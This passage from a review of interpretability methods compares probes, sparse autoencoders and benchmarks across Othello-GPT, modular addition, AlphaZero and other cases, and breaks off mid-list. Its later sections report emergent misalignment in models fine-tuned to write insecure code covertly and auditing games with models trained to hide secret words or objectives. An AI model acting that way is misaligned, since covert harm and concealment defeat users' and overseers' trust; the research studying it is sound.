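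The account had passed both a null model and a causal test, but it was still partly wrong. Nanda corrected it in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* by looking at individual neurons. He noticed that some fired on every other move. One neuron in layer 5 seemed to detect a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 when black was to move, and the opposite colours when white was to move. If the discs are described as "theirs" and "mine" instead of white and black, the condition is the same on every move.

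A small calculation shows why the linear probes failed. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when m × t = 1:

| Player to move | Owner of the disc | m | t | m × t | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Mine | 1 | 1 | 1 | Black |
| Black | Theirs | −1 | 1 | −1 | White |
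| White | Mine | 1 | −1 | −1 | White |
| White | Theirs | −1 | −1 | 1 | Black |

No straight line in the plane of m and t separates the black cases from the white ones. A probe with a hidden layer can do the multiplication itself, and Nanda suspects that the earlier probe had learned to do this.

The same calculation suggests why the causal test didn't reveal the mistake. Within a single position, t is fixed, so making a disc "blacker" means raising m if black is to move and lowering m if white is. An intervention based on the wrong concept therefore still moves the activation along the direction the network uses.

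Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then tested the restated concept on the whole board:

| Probe | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 75.0% |
| With a hidden layer, black/white/empty | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 99.6% |

They could also change a disc in the model's representation of the board by adding a single direction to the activations. The predicted moves then averaged 0.10 errors per position, compared with 0.12 for the earlier, more complicated method and 2.72 with no intervention. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reported that the linear probe worked even on a single-layer OthelloGPT.

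Bottom-up work supplied the new concept, and an ordinary top-down probe confirmed it on all 64 squares. Theory also contributed, because Nanda expected networks to store features as directions and so was suspicious of a representation that only non-linear probes could read. Chris Olah had predicted that the non-linear probe was doing a computation on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who worked on both papers, thought the representation was truly non-linear. Nanda and colleagues describe the original choice of concept as an example of the danger of "projecting our preconceptions".

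Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which learn a dictionary of features without labels, did not solve the problem on their own. Huben and others reported in 2024 that SAEs found only 9 of 180 board-state features in OthelloGPT. Other researchers have since recovered more of the board with SAEs, but the useful clue in this case came from a person looking closely at one neuron.

### What the Othello probes add to the list of moves

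A probe can score well on Othello without any information about which discs have flipped. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a baseline that uses who played each square and when, but does not compute flips. It classified 80% of squares correctly as black, white or empty. A linear probe on the network's activations classified only 74% correctly, which might have looked like partial success without the baseline.

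For the other probes, Garg calculated the share of the possible improvement that each one achieved:

share = (probe accuracy − baseline accuracy) / (1 − baseline accuracy)

The non-linear black and white probe scored 0.89 against a baseline of 0.80, a share of 45%. The linear "mine" and "theirs" probe scored 0.99 against 0.81, a share of 92%. Garg trained the probes on fewer positions than the original studies, so these figures are probably too low. They still support the restated concept more strongly than raw accuracy does, because the baseline already contains everything except the flips.

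The corrected account treated the board as 192 separate directions, three for each square. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, asked whether these directions have common parts. Their probe gives each square s a vector r and each label c ("mine", "theirs" or "empty") a vector f. It converts the activation into a matrix B and scores each combination by

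score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f_c

A high score means that square s has label c. This probe reached 99% accuracy with 57.5% as many parameters as the linear probes. The full-sized version's parameters also reproduced the directions of separately trained linear probes almost exactly. Using this structure to change one square, or several at once, altered the predicted moves as expected.

This extension was top-down, since it tested a scheme for combining roles and values that Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990. The result shows that directions that seem independent can share a simpler structure, which separate probes would never reveal. The interventions do not show that OthelloGPT uses the factored form, because the plain linear directions worked about as well.

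### Whether OthelloGPT has a single world model

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues had already found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often had the right set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. The board representation still mattered, since changing it late in the game left 0.112 errors per position, compared with 1.988 without the intervention. They suggested that the network has several circuits, including simpler ones that work when few squares are empty.

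Later studies of the neurons found many local rules. One early neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs" if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied. The rule sometimes gives the wrong answer, which later layers correct, and it does not apply to similar lines elsewhere on the board. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) also describes work by Singh and others, who fitted a decision tree to every neuron and found that neurons for the trapping rule were concentrated in layers 5 and 6. A large collection of such rules could produce an accurate board without any general procedure for flipping discs, and probing the finished board can't show which of the two the network uses.

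A claim about the board in one version of OthelloGPT may not hold for another with the same design. Cao and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Vafa and others that tested a version trained on championship games. It accepted a next move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. When the experimenters replaced a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, it mostly produced invalid games. The version trained on random games did not have these problems.

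Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether networks rely on the board when they learn something new. They gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, trained the network further on a few examples, and examined its predictions for other games. A network that relied on the board should give the same label to two games that reached the same position, and often different labels to different positions. The networks showed this pattern only weakly. They tended instead to generalise according to which moves were legal next, so two boards with the same legal moves would tend to get the same label even if their discs differed.

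This doesn't contradict the probing results, because a network can represent the board and use it to choose moves without relying on it when learning an unrelated task. It does weaken the claim that OthelloGPT has a world model, if that means a description it can reuse for any purpose. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, reached a more favourable conclusion after studying seven language models. The models had similar board features, and matching those features to the board without supervision was up to 99% accurate. However, that is evidence about whether the models represent the board and how similarly they do so, not about how flexibly they can use it.

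Cao and colleagues have since studied whether the network represents the rules of the game as well as the board. Linear probes distinguished legal moves from illegal ones, and also distinguished three kinds of violation, such as playing on an occupied square. They also built a detector that works without labels by measuring how far the activation moves from one turn to the next. It detected illegal moves with an AUROC of about 0.68. Measuring the distance between SAE latents instead raised this to about 0.75, but that was the best result from eight SAE designs, so some of the improvement may be luck. The detector also shows only a correlation, and they leave the causal test to future work.

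### The clock account of modular addition

Addition modulo p keeps only the remainder after division by p. Modulo 5, for example, 3 + 4 = 2. In 2023, Nanda, Chan and others trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. They wanted to understand grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns to handle new ones. They started without a candidate algorithm, and periodic patterns in the network's weights and activations led them to analyse it with Fourier methods, which break a pattern into waves.

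The algorithm they found places every number on a circle. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares it to a clock. For a modulus p and a whole number k, the network represents a as

Eₐ = (cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πk/p

Adding two numbers means adding their angles, which the network can do with identities such as

cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v

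It then gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct remainder.

With p = 5 and k = 1, each step is 72 degrees. The number 3 is at 216 degrees and 4 is at 288. Their sum is 504 degrees, which is one full turn plus 144 degrees, and that is the position of 2. With k = 2, each step is 144 degrees. The scores for 3 + 4 are:

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | Total |
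|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |

Either circle gives the right answer on its own, but using both increases the lead over the best wrong answer from 0.69 to 2.50. The larger lead matters more with a larger modulus. Modulo 113, the nearest wrong answers on the first circle score 0.998, barely below the correct one. The trained network used five circles, and cosines of this form explained about 95% of the variance in its output scores.

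### The pizza account and what the two have in common

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a network need not implement the Fourier formula literally. In 2023, Zhong and others found a second way to do the task, which they called the pizza algorithm. According to *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), a clock network combines the two inputs by multiplying their components, while a pizza network adds the vectors Eₐ and E_b.

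The sum of two vectors to points on a circle has an angle halfway between theirs. For 3 and 4 modulo 5, the vectors are (−0.81, −0.59) and (0.31, −0.95). Their sum is (−0.50, −1.54), with an angle of 252 degrees and a length of 1.62. For 0 and 2, which add up to the same remainder, the vector sum is (0.19, 0.59), with an angle of 72 degrees and a length of 0.62. The two vector sums point in opposite directions along one line through the centre, like the two halves of a cut across a pizza. Later neurons can compute something like an absolute value, which ignores the direction along the line and recovers the answer.

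In a clock network, the score for the right answer doesn't depend on the difference between a and b. In a pizza network with one circle, the score is proportional to |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, so it is higher for 3 + 4 than for 0 + 2. Zhong and others used this as one way to tell the two algorithms apart. They found clocks in transformers with ordinary learned attention, and pizzas in transformers whose attention gave every input equal weight.

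Both approaches contributed to this correction. The clock came from bottom-up inspection. It then served as a hypothesis with testable predictions, which a slightly different network did not match. Both networks contain circles, so checking only for circles would not have revealed the difference.

*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the Fourier account in recurrent networks, which read their inputs one after another. At two frequencies, cosines and sines of the summed angle matched the relevant part of the last hidden state with a relative error below 1%. This is strong evidence that the network arrives at the summed angle, but weaker evidence for the multiplication that the account says comes first, since other computations could lead to the same result.

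*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clocks and pizzas are two versions of a more general method, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets one identify a number from several remainders. For example, among the numbers from 0 to 14, only 8 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors to divide by, but a neuron can approximate a remainder. One neuron in a pizza network with this modulus had a frequency of 15. Since 59/15 is about 3.93, whenever the neuron responded strongly to a number, it also responded strongly to the numbers 4 above and 4 below. Together, groups of neurons with different frequencies narrow down the answer.

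The paper shows the same pattern in a clock network. When it relabels the inputs to remove the differences in frequency, the pizza neurons look almost the same as simpler ones. This simplifies the account, but the earlier distinction still holds, because networks can follow the same general plan and combine their inputs differently. A researcher who wants to predict the effect of changing the attention layer needs to know which of the two ways the network combines them.

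### Rival accounts of group operations

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. The rearrangements of several objects also form a group, though here the order of the two steps can matter. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda expected in 2023 that networks would handle such groups with a generalised version of the clock. Representation theory assigns each element a a matrix ρ(a), such that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. The score for a candidate answer c is then

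score(c) = trace(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹)

where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With three objects and the ordinary matrices for rearranging them, the trace counts how many objects end up where they started. The right answer undoes the combined rearrangement completely and scores 3. Any other answer leaves either a swap, which scores 1, or a rotation of all three objects, which scores 0.

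Stander and others studied the neurons of networks trained on the 120 rearrangements of five objects, and came to a different conclusion. They found neurons that sort rearrangements into cosets, which are equal-sized classes defined by a smaller group inside the full group of rearrangements. For example, rearrangements of three objects can be sorted by where they move the third object. If rearrangement b moves it to the first place, and rearrangement a then moves whatever is in the first place to the second, the combined rearrangement moves it to the second place. Two of the six rearrangements do this, and tracking another object leaves only one.

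It can be hard to tell from the output which description is right. In the example with three objects, the trace is also the number of objects that the candidate answer and the correct one send to the same place. A network could therefore get the same scores by multiplying matrices or by counting matches between cosets. Stander and others argued that the evidence for matrix multiplication was also compatible with their account, so the identifiability problem arises even in a network that people can study in full.

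In 2024 Wilson Wu and others described structure that neither account included and used it to partly reconcile the two. They also held their explanation to a much higher standard by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for the network without testing every input. For five objects, the proof ran about three times faster than checking every case and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. For the other 55%, it is unclear whether the explanation is incomplete or the proof is too loose. They could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone. The method works only for networks this small, but it tests whether an explanation accounts for the network's success, which a good correlation with a few neurons does not.

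### Known and unfamiliar concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and evaluates positions, and a search procedure uses these to explore possible continuations. McGrath and others published a study of the network in 2022 that began with human chess knowledge. They computed a long list of known concepts for a large set of positions and trained linear probes to predict them at different layers and many stages of training. In *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, Poupart (2024) summarises the result as showing that the network represents concepts such as attacks and material advantage linearly.

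The study could find only concepts on the list, and a high score is stronger evidence of computation by the network for some concepts than for others. Material advantage, for example, is a weighted count of the pieces on the board, and so already a linear function of the network's input. A threat of checkmate takes more computation to detect. McGrath and others also factorised the activations without labels, which produced patterns that did not depend on the list.

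Schut and others wanted to find concepts that AlphaZero had and chess players lacked, so they could not start from a list of known concepts. They took positions where the search ranked one continuation above another, recorded the network's activations for both, and looked for a direction along which the higher-ranked continuation always had the higher value. Poupart calls these dynamic concepts because they depend on a sequence of positions instead of a single one.

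This method combines the two approaches, because it assumes that a good plan differs from a rejected one along a single direction but doesn't name a concept. Several directions may separate the preferred plans from the rejected ones equally well. Suppose the differences between the preferred and rejected activations are (1, 2) and (2, −1) in two examples. Their dot products with the direction (1, 0) are 1 and 2, and with (1, 0.5) they are 2 and 1.5. All four are positive, so the examples don't determine which direction is the concept. Schut and others preferred directions with few non-zero entries, which narrows the choice but adds another assumption.

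They then filtered the candidates for teachability and novelty. To test teachability, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, and checked whether it got better at choosing the stronger version's moves in other positions with the same concept. To test novelty, they compared activations from AlphaZero's games with activations from human games, and kept the directions that were easier to reconstruct from the AlphaZero games.

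Finally, they showed the surviving concepts to four leading grandmasters. Each first solved a set of positions unaided, then studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

This is an unusually demanding test of a bottom-up result, because people had to apply an idea to positions they had not seen. The result suggests that the selected positions had something in common that an expert could learn from examples, but it doesn't show that the grandmasters learned the concept the direction represents. They may have become more familiar with AlphaZero's style, or more willing to consider moves that look wrong to a human player. With only four participants and no comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero moves, the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.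 It also tested whether the examples helped people, not whether AlphaZero uses the direction when it chooses a move.

Poupart extended this work to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero. He trained an SAE on pairs of good and poor continuations, with one group of latents for what the two have in common and another for what distinguishes them. Some latents seemed to represent ideas such as the safety of a piece or a threat from a rook, though he chose these examples by hand. But when he tested whether a linear classifier could use the distinguishing latents to separate good continuations from poor ones, its F1 score was 0.566, barely better than the 0.537 it got with the common latents.

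He also found latents with different meanings for white and black. Leela flips the board when black is to move, so similar positions can have quite different inputs. He suggests pairing positions in which black is to move, much like the adjustment that made the Othello probes work.

### Two routes to emergent misalignment

In early 2025, Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The resulting model also gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. It was unclear why training on insecure code affected the model's answers to unrelated questions.

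Later that year, Wang and others at OpenAI studied this with a sparse autoencoder they had trained on GPT-4o's activations from before the harmful fine-tuning. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompts and selected the 1,000 latents whose average activation had risen most. They then steered with each of these latents to find which ones changed how often the model gave misaligned answers.

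The latent with the strongest effect responded to text such as quotations from morally dubious characters, and the researchers called it the "toxic persona" latent. Steering the original model towards it produced misaligned answers, and steering fine-tuned models away from it made such answers less frequent. The latent was more active in misaligned models whose training data contained other kinds of bad advice. In some cases it became more active when only 5% of the training data was incorrect, before the model's answers showed any misalignment. Several other latents also contributed to the misalignment, including some related to sarcasm and satire.

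Soligo and others used a more direct method in the same year. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice, using only nine very small added components, and had another language model judge the answers. To find a direction for misalignment, they subtracted the model's mean activations on aligned answers from its mean activations on misaligned ones. Removing this direction from the activations greatly reduced misalignment, both in that model and in others with larger added components and different harmful training data. This suggests that different kinds of narrow training had led to similar internal changes.

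The two studies had to assume different things:

| | SAE comparison | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| Before the search | Features are sparse, and the dictionary contains the relevant ones | Someone can define misalignment well enough to sort the answers |
| During the search | The relevant latents become more active after fine-tuning | One direction captures most of the difference |
| Where human judgement entered | Judging the steered answers and naming the latents | Judging the answers used to find the direction |
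| What came out | Several latents with separate descriptions | One direction with no description beyond "misaligned" |

The SAE comparison still partly depended on human concepts, because the final ranking used each latent's effect on misalignment as a judge had defined it. Its main advantage was that it suggested an explanation without anyone specifying personas in the search. The latent already responded to dubious characters in ordinary text, so the fine-tuning may have strengthened a kind of character the model had learned to imitate earlier. The difference of means required no dictionary and gave a simple way to test whether the same direction mattered in many models, but it couldn't show whether that direction represented a character, hostility or a mixture.

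Both groups found directions that could increase or reduce broad misalignment, but they may not have found the same thing. They studied different models, whose activation spaces cannot be compared directly, and an intervention can work even if its direction only partly matches the relevant one. For example, suppose that a toxic persona and sarcasm have perpendicular directions, and that the difference of means is 0.8 times the first plus 0.6 times the second. Removing the component along this mixture from an activation of (1, 0), which contains only the toxic persona, leaves (0.36, −0.48). The persona's value falls by 64%, even though the removed direction is partly sarcasm.

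A fair comparison would apply both methods to the same fine-tuned model and express the difference of means in terms of the SAE's latents. If the persona latent accounted for most of that difference, the two methods would have found nearly the same thing. If several latents contributed, the next step would be to remove them one at a time and see which kinds of misaligned answers disappear.

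## What head-to-head comparisons have measured

Benchmarks test several methods on the same model and data and score them the same way, unlike the two studies of emergent misalignment. But most benchmarks compare particular tools, and one tool can beat another for reasons unrelated to whether the researcher started from a concept or from the network.

### Classifying texts with and without a dictionary

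If an SAE's latents match meaningful concepts, a classifier that uses a few well-chosen latents should need fewer training examples than one that uses the whole activation. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. The main results come from Gemma 2 9B, and most of the classifiers used only the activation at the last token of each text.

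Each SAE probe was a logistic regression trained on the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the positive and negative training texts. Five standard classifiers, from logistic regression to a small neural network, used the raw activation instead.

Kantamneni and colleagues measured whether a practitioner does better when SAE probes are among the available methods. Their hypothetical practitioner tries every method, keeps the one with the highest AUROC on validation data, and then evaluates it on the test data. Trying many SAE probes and reporting whichever did best on the test data would have made SAEs look better than they were. Under this procedure, an extra option can lower performance. If logistic regression scores 0.90 in validation and 0.89 on the test, and an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87, the practitioner switches to the SAE probe and test AUROC falls by 0.02.

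With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse on average than when SAE probes weren't an option. The experimenters then made the tasks harder by cutting the training examples to as few as two, making one class rare, or flipping up to half of the labels. SAE probes brought no average improvement in any of these conditions. On eight tasks with altered test texts, they often generalised worse than logistic regression. In one of these tasks, recognising the phrase "living room", a latent for the phrase scored 0.99 on English texts but 0.64 on French translations, because it didn't fire on the French phrase at all.

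Bricken and others had earlier reported a slight advantage on one dataset for SAE probes that used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, SAE probes beat the last-token baselines on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2% when the probes used only the last token. When they also let the baselines use every token, through a learned weighting, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%, so much of the apparent advantage had come from limiting the baselines to the last token.

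Kantamneni and colleagues hold the model, the layer and the labelled examples fixed. The SAE was trained without labels, but the experimenters used labels to choose its latents, so both sides start from a named concept. The study therefore compares two descriptions of the same activation as inputs to a top-down search. Kantamneni and colleagues call probing a proxy for usefulness, and note that even a dictionary of the model's true features might improve a classifier only slightly.

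### Five hundred concepts to detect and steer

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting a concept in a text and for steering a model to write about it. The comparison covered two layers in each of two sizes of Gemma 2, with 500 concepts per layer sampled from a public list of descriptions of SAE latents. Each concept had 144 training texts and about 72 test texts, mostly written by a language model. Some of the test texts were hard negatives, which use a related word in a sense that doesn't fit the concept.

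In the steering test, each method had to bring the concept into the model's answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it included the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and read fluently (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

or 0 if any rating is 0. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while 2, 2 and 0 give nothing, so a method can't score well by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" in answer to everything. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths, picked the best for each concept on half of the instructions, and scored it on the other half.

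| Method | What it starts from | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A description of the concept | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | Texts with the concept | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both jobs | Labelled texts | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | Labelled texts | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its description | A dictionary and its descriptions | 0.695 | 0.165 |
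| SAE latent, chosen with labels | A dictionary and labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Reading vector (PCA on differences) | The same texts without labels | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Linear probe | Labelled texts | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | Labelled texts | 0.914 | Not tested |

The two SAE rows suggest that the latents' descriptions caused much of the detection problem. Detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when the experimenters ignored the descriptions and used labelled texts to find the best latent. In one example from Kantamneni and colleagues, a latent detected Italian subjects with an AUROC of 0.989 although its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

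The high score for counting words is a reason to give little weight to small differences at the top of the detection column. Language models tend to use predictable vocabulary when they write about a concept, so a method can detect the concept from the words alone, without access to activations.

Choosing SAE latents with labels did not improve steering. The linear probe had nearly the best detection score, but it steered less well than either SAE method. The reading vector from *Representation Engineering* also steered less well than an SAE latent. Methods that start from labelled texts therefore ranged from well above the SAEs to below them, and in this benchmark the choice of method made more difference than the starting point. Difference of means did better than the SAEs on average, but results varied a lot by concept, and it won only 58.7% of the comparisons on individual concepts, with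 ties counted as half.

Taking the concepts from descriptions of SAE latents should guarantee a suitable latent for every concept, but where a description is wrong, the SAE is tested on a concept that its latent never represented. Wu and colleagues add that the list is skewed towards particular words and phrases and misses more abstract concepts. For the smaller model, they also had to use SAEs trained on the version of Gemma without instruction tuning, which may have hurt the SAEs' performance.

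In response to results like these, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in 2025 that it would give SAE research a lower priority, according to *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026).

### Finding a variable that someone has specified

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) is a benchmark with four tasks and five models. One track tests methods for finding circuits. The other tests methods for finding where a network holds a given variable from a hypothesised algorithm. The benchmark scores the answers with interchange interventions, which swap values between runs.

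Distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the subspace to swap, did best on the second track. SAE latents did no better than neurons (here, the untransformed entries of the activation). This track tests causal use more directly than AxBench's detection scores do, but it favors DAS, which trains on the same kind of swap that the benchmark scores, whereas an SAE is trained without any information about the variable. The result shows that supervision helps when the researcher can say exactly what to look for. The track does not measure how well a method finds variables that nobody has specified.

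*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a follow-up competition, entries with non-linear components improved substantially on earlier scores for finding variables. Sutter and colleagues found that flexible maps could align an algorithm with a network of random weights, so these entries need to be tested on such a network before anyone interprets their gains as better localisation.

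### Better results from choosing latents differently

Later work suggests that the benchmarks used the wrong latents for steering. *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives each latent two scores. Both use the words that the latent's direction would make more likely if it were fed straight into the model's output layer. The input score measures how well those words match the text that activates the latent, and the output score measures how well they match what the model writes when steered with the latent.

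Latents with high output scores steered much better. Those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they looked relevant to the concept. This would explain why choosing latents by detection didn't help in AxBench, and it fits the Portuguese latents in *SAEScientist-Bench*, where responding to a language and producing it were separate properties. The tests used single latents in the residual stream of Gemma 2 models, so they provide little evidence about combinations of latents or other model families.

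A common shortcut for steering is to use the few latents whose activations correlate most strongly with the desired behaviour. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that these were not the best latents for steering across several tasks. Latents whose directions resembled that of a trained probe tended to steer about equally well, perhaps because feature splitting had divided one concept among them.

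In *Steering LLMs?*, the strongest reply to AxBench, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used a supervised procedure to select and label latents and came close to the benchmark's LoRA score. This is a large improvement on the original SAE results, but prompting is still well ahead if the original averages are a guide. They also found that steering may not require a very sparse dictionary.

Each of these improvements adds information about the target concept or about a latent's effect on the output. They show that a dictionary can contain good steering directions that its descriptions and firing patterns don't reveal, but not that the dictionary alone is enough to find them.

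### The case for using SAEs on unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that the benchmarks tested SAEs on the wrong tasks. They claim that SAEs may be weaker at detection and steering, where someone names the concept before the work begins, but are especially useful for finding concepts that no one has named in advance, as when a researcher wants to know which properties of a headline attract readers.

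A finding can count as "unknown" here even if the concept involved is familiar. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that surprising headlines get more clicks.

They give two reasons for the weak results on known concepts. An SAE's reconstruction loses some of the information in the activation, so a classifier that reads the latents receives less information. Prompting is hard to beat at steering because developers train models to follow instructions, and including a concept in an answer is an easy instruction to follow. However, neither prompting nor a probe supplies a list of candidate concepts to someone who doesn't know which ones to look for.

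Errors also matter less in the second kind of task. A latent for headlines about protests that misses a third of them is a poor detector, but it can still lead a researcher to suspect that protests affect readership. The researcher can then test that hypothesis by labeling the headlines directly, without using the latent. The test can reject a bad hypothesis, but it can't recover a good one that the dictionary never produced.

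The main evidence is a 2025 study by Movva and others. They trained an SAE on embeddings of the texts in a dataset, selected the latents that best predicted an outcome such as clicks on headlines or the party of a speaker in Congress, and had a language model describe those latents. This produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than prompting a language model for hypotheses, topic modelling, counting short phrases, or selecting dimensions of the embeddings without an SAE. Human raters also found its hypotheses more helpful.

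Every method is given the same texts and outcome, so this is a fair comparison of ways to generate hypotheses. But most of the alternatives also divide up the data without starting from a named concept, so it mainly compares bottom-up tools with each other. A latent can also pick out headlines about protests, and readers can prefer those headlines, whether or not the embedding model uses that latent's direction. The result therefore supports using SAEs to explore data, but doesn't show whether they describe how a network computes.

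In their sparse-probing work, Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that a latent for ungrammatical text often did not match the labels in a well-known collection of sentences marked as grammatical or not. Three language models then judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote differed from 25% of the labels. In a set of texts by humans and by ChatGPT, a latent that fired mostly on punctuation led the researchers to discover that ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop.

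These discoveries exposed unknown problems, but the experimenters later found that ordinary logistic regression could have revealed both. Most of its disagreements with the grammar labels were also mistakes in the labels, and when they ran the other classifier over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it responded most to punctuation. The comparison is slightly unfair to the SAE, because by then the experimenters knew what they would find. But it shows that examining what a probe for a known concept responds to can reveal something unexpected.

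### Searching the data without training a dictionary

In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) tested whether SAEs and activation oracles reveal anything that a search of ordinary activations would not. They recorded 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents and stored each with the text around its token. A language-model agent called HARP receives a new activation without its source text and looks up the most similar stored activations.

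If the retrieved texts are mostly about music, HARP averages some of their activations into a direction and removes that direction from the new activation, as in amnesic probing. The agent searches again with the remaining activation, checks that the music theme is gone, and looks for the next theme. Nobody names a concept in advance, and the only trained networks involved are the language model being studied and the agent.

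In one test, HARP, an SAE and an activation oracle each named five concepts present in the average activation of a passage. A language model judged how many of the passage's main concepts the answers covered, and HARP's coverage was 1.6 to 1.9 times that of the two trained methods. This is evidence against the idea that discovering unknown concepts requires an SAE, but Movva and others studied a different task. They trained an SAE on the dataset they were studying and used it to find patterns across all of it, while this test used a general SAE to describe one passage at a time. SAEs also learn from single tokens, so they may work poorly on an average over a whole passage.

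HARP also got some help. It did poorly at first on summaries of US legislation because its documents contained little legal text, so Balasubramanian and Feizi added more. They reasonably present this as an advantage of a method that needs no retraining, but it also means they adapted one of the three methods after seeing it fail on the test material.

They then looked for information that models had learned to conceal. In one experiment, 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B each gave hints about a secret word without saying it. In another, the model had learned to assume the user was male or female.

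| Correct answers | HARP | Activation oracle | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret word | 73% | 80% | 51% |
| User's gender | 94% | 91% | 72% |

According to the abstract, HARP outperforms both trained methods on such tasks, but the oracle did better on the secret words. HARP still came close with only one search per word, which suggests that much of the oracle's success consists of recognising what an activation resembles. The search for a secret word began without a candidate, while the test for gender started from a direction built from contrasting examples, much like an ordinary probe.

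HARP combines directions only linearly and works on one layer, so it would miss concepts that a network stores in other forms or computes in several steps.

### Planted behaviours

Auditing games test whether a tool helps someone discover what is unusual about a model. Researchers fine-tune a model to have a hidden objective, a peculiar habit or a secret, and an auditor who doesn't know what they planted tries to find it. The tool's uplift is how much better auditors do with it than without it. Marks and others published such a game in 2025, and Sheshadri and others published a collection of models for testing auditors in 2026. Karvonen and colleagues report that tools like SAEs and activation oracles have given clear uplift in these settings.

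This seems to support Peng, Movva and colleagues, since the auditor is looking for an unknown, but narrow fine-tuning tends to make the planted behaviour easy to spot. In a model with a secret word, for example, an auditor can list the concepts active just before the answer and pick out one that appears nowhere in the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues say that similar strategies work on the models from Marks and others. They also cite 2026 work by Szablewski and others showing that results depend heavily on how researchers planted the behaviour, so success on one such model is weak evidence that a method will work on another.

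An auditor who has an unaltered copy of the model may not need to examine the model's internals. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) compares only what two models write. For each group of related prompts, one language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and describes a difference between them. Another language model then tries to tell from that description which model wrote each of a set of new answers, and the researchers correct for the number of descriptions tested.

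Researchers gave a model one of 36 personas and tried to detect it using prompts about other subjects. At least one description identified the persona in every run, and on average 65% of the prompt groups produced a correct description. Nearly all the groups produced a description that passed the statistical test, so about a third found a real difference between the models other than the planted persona. The personas came from an instruction in the prompt, and the model did not try to hide them. A behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances would be much harder to find this way. The study did not compare the method with tools that read activations.

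### Behaviours that nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues wanted a test based on behaviour that arises by itself. Their system, CHIVE, works in four steps:

1. Collect 30 answers from a model to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations.
2. Have a language model read the answers and flag unexpected behaviour.
3. Have an agent run 10 to 15 experiments, each of which edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour occurs in 30 new answers.
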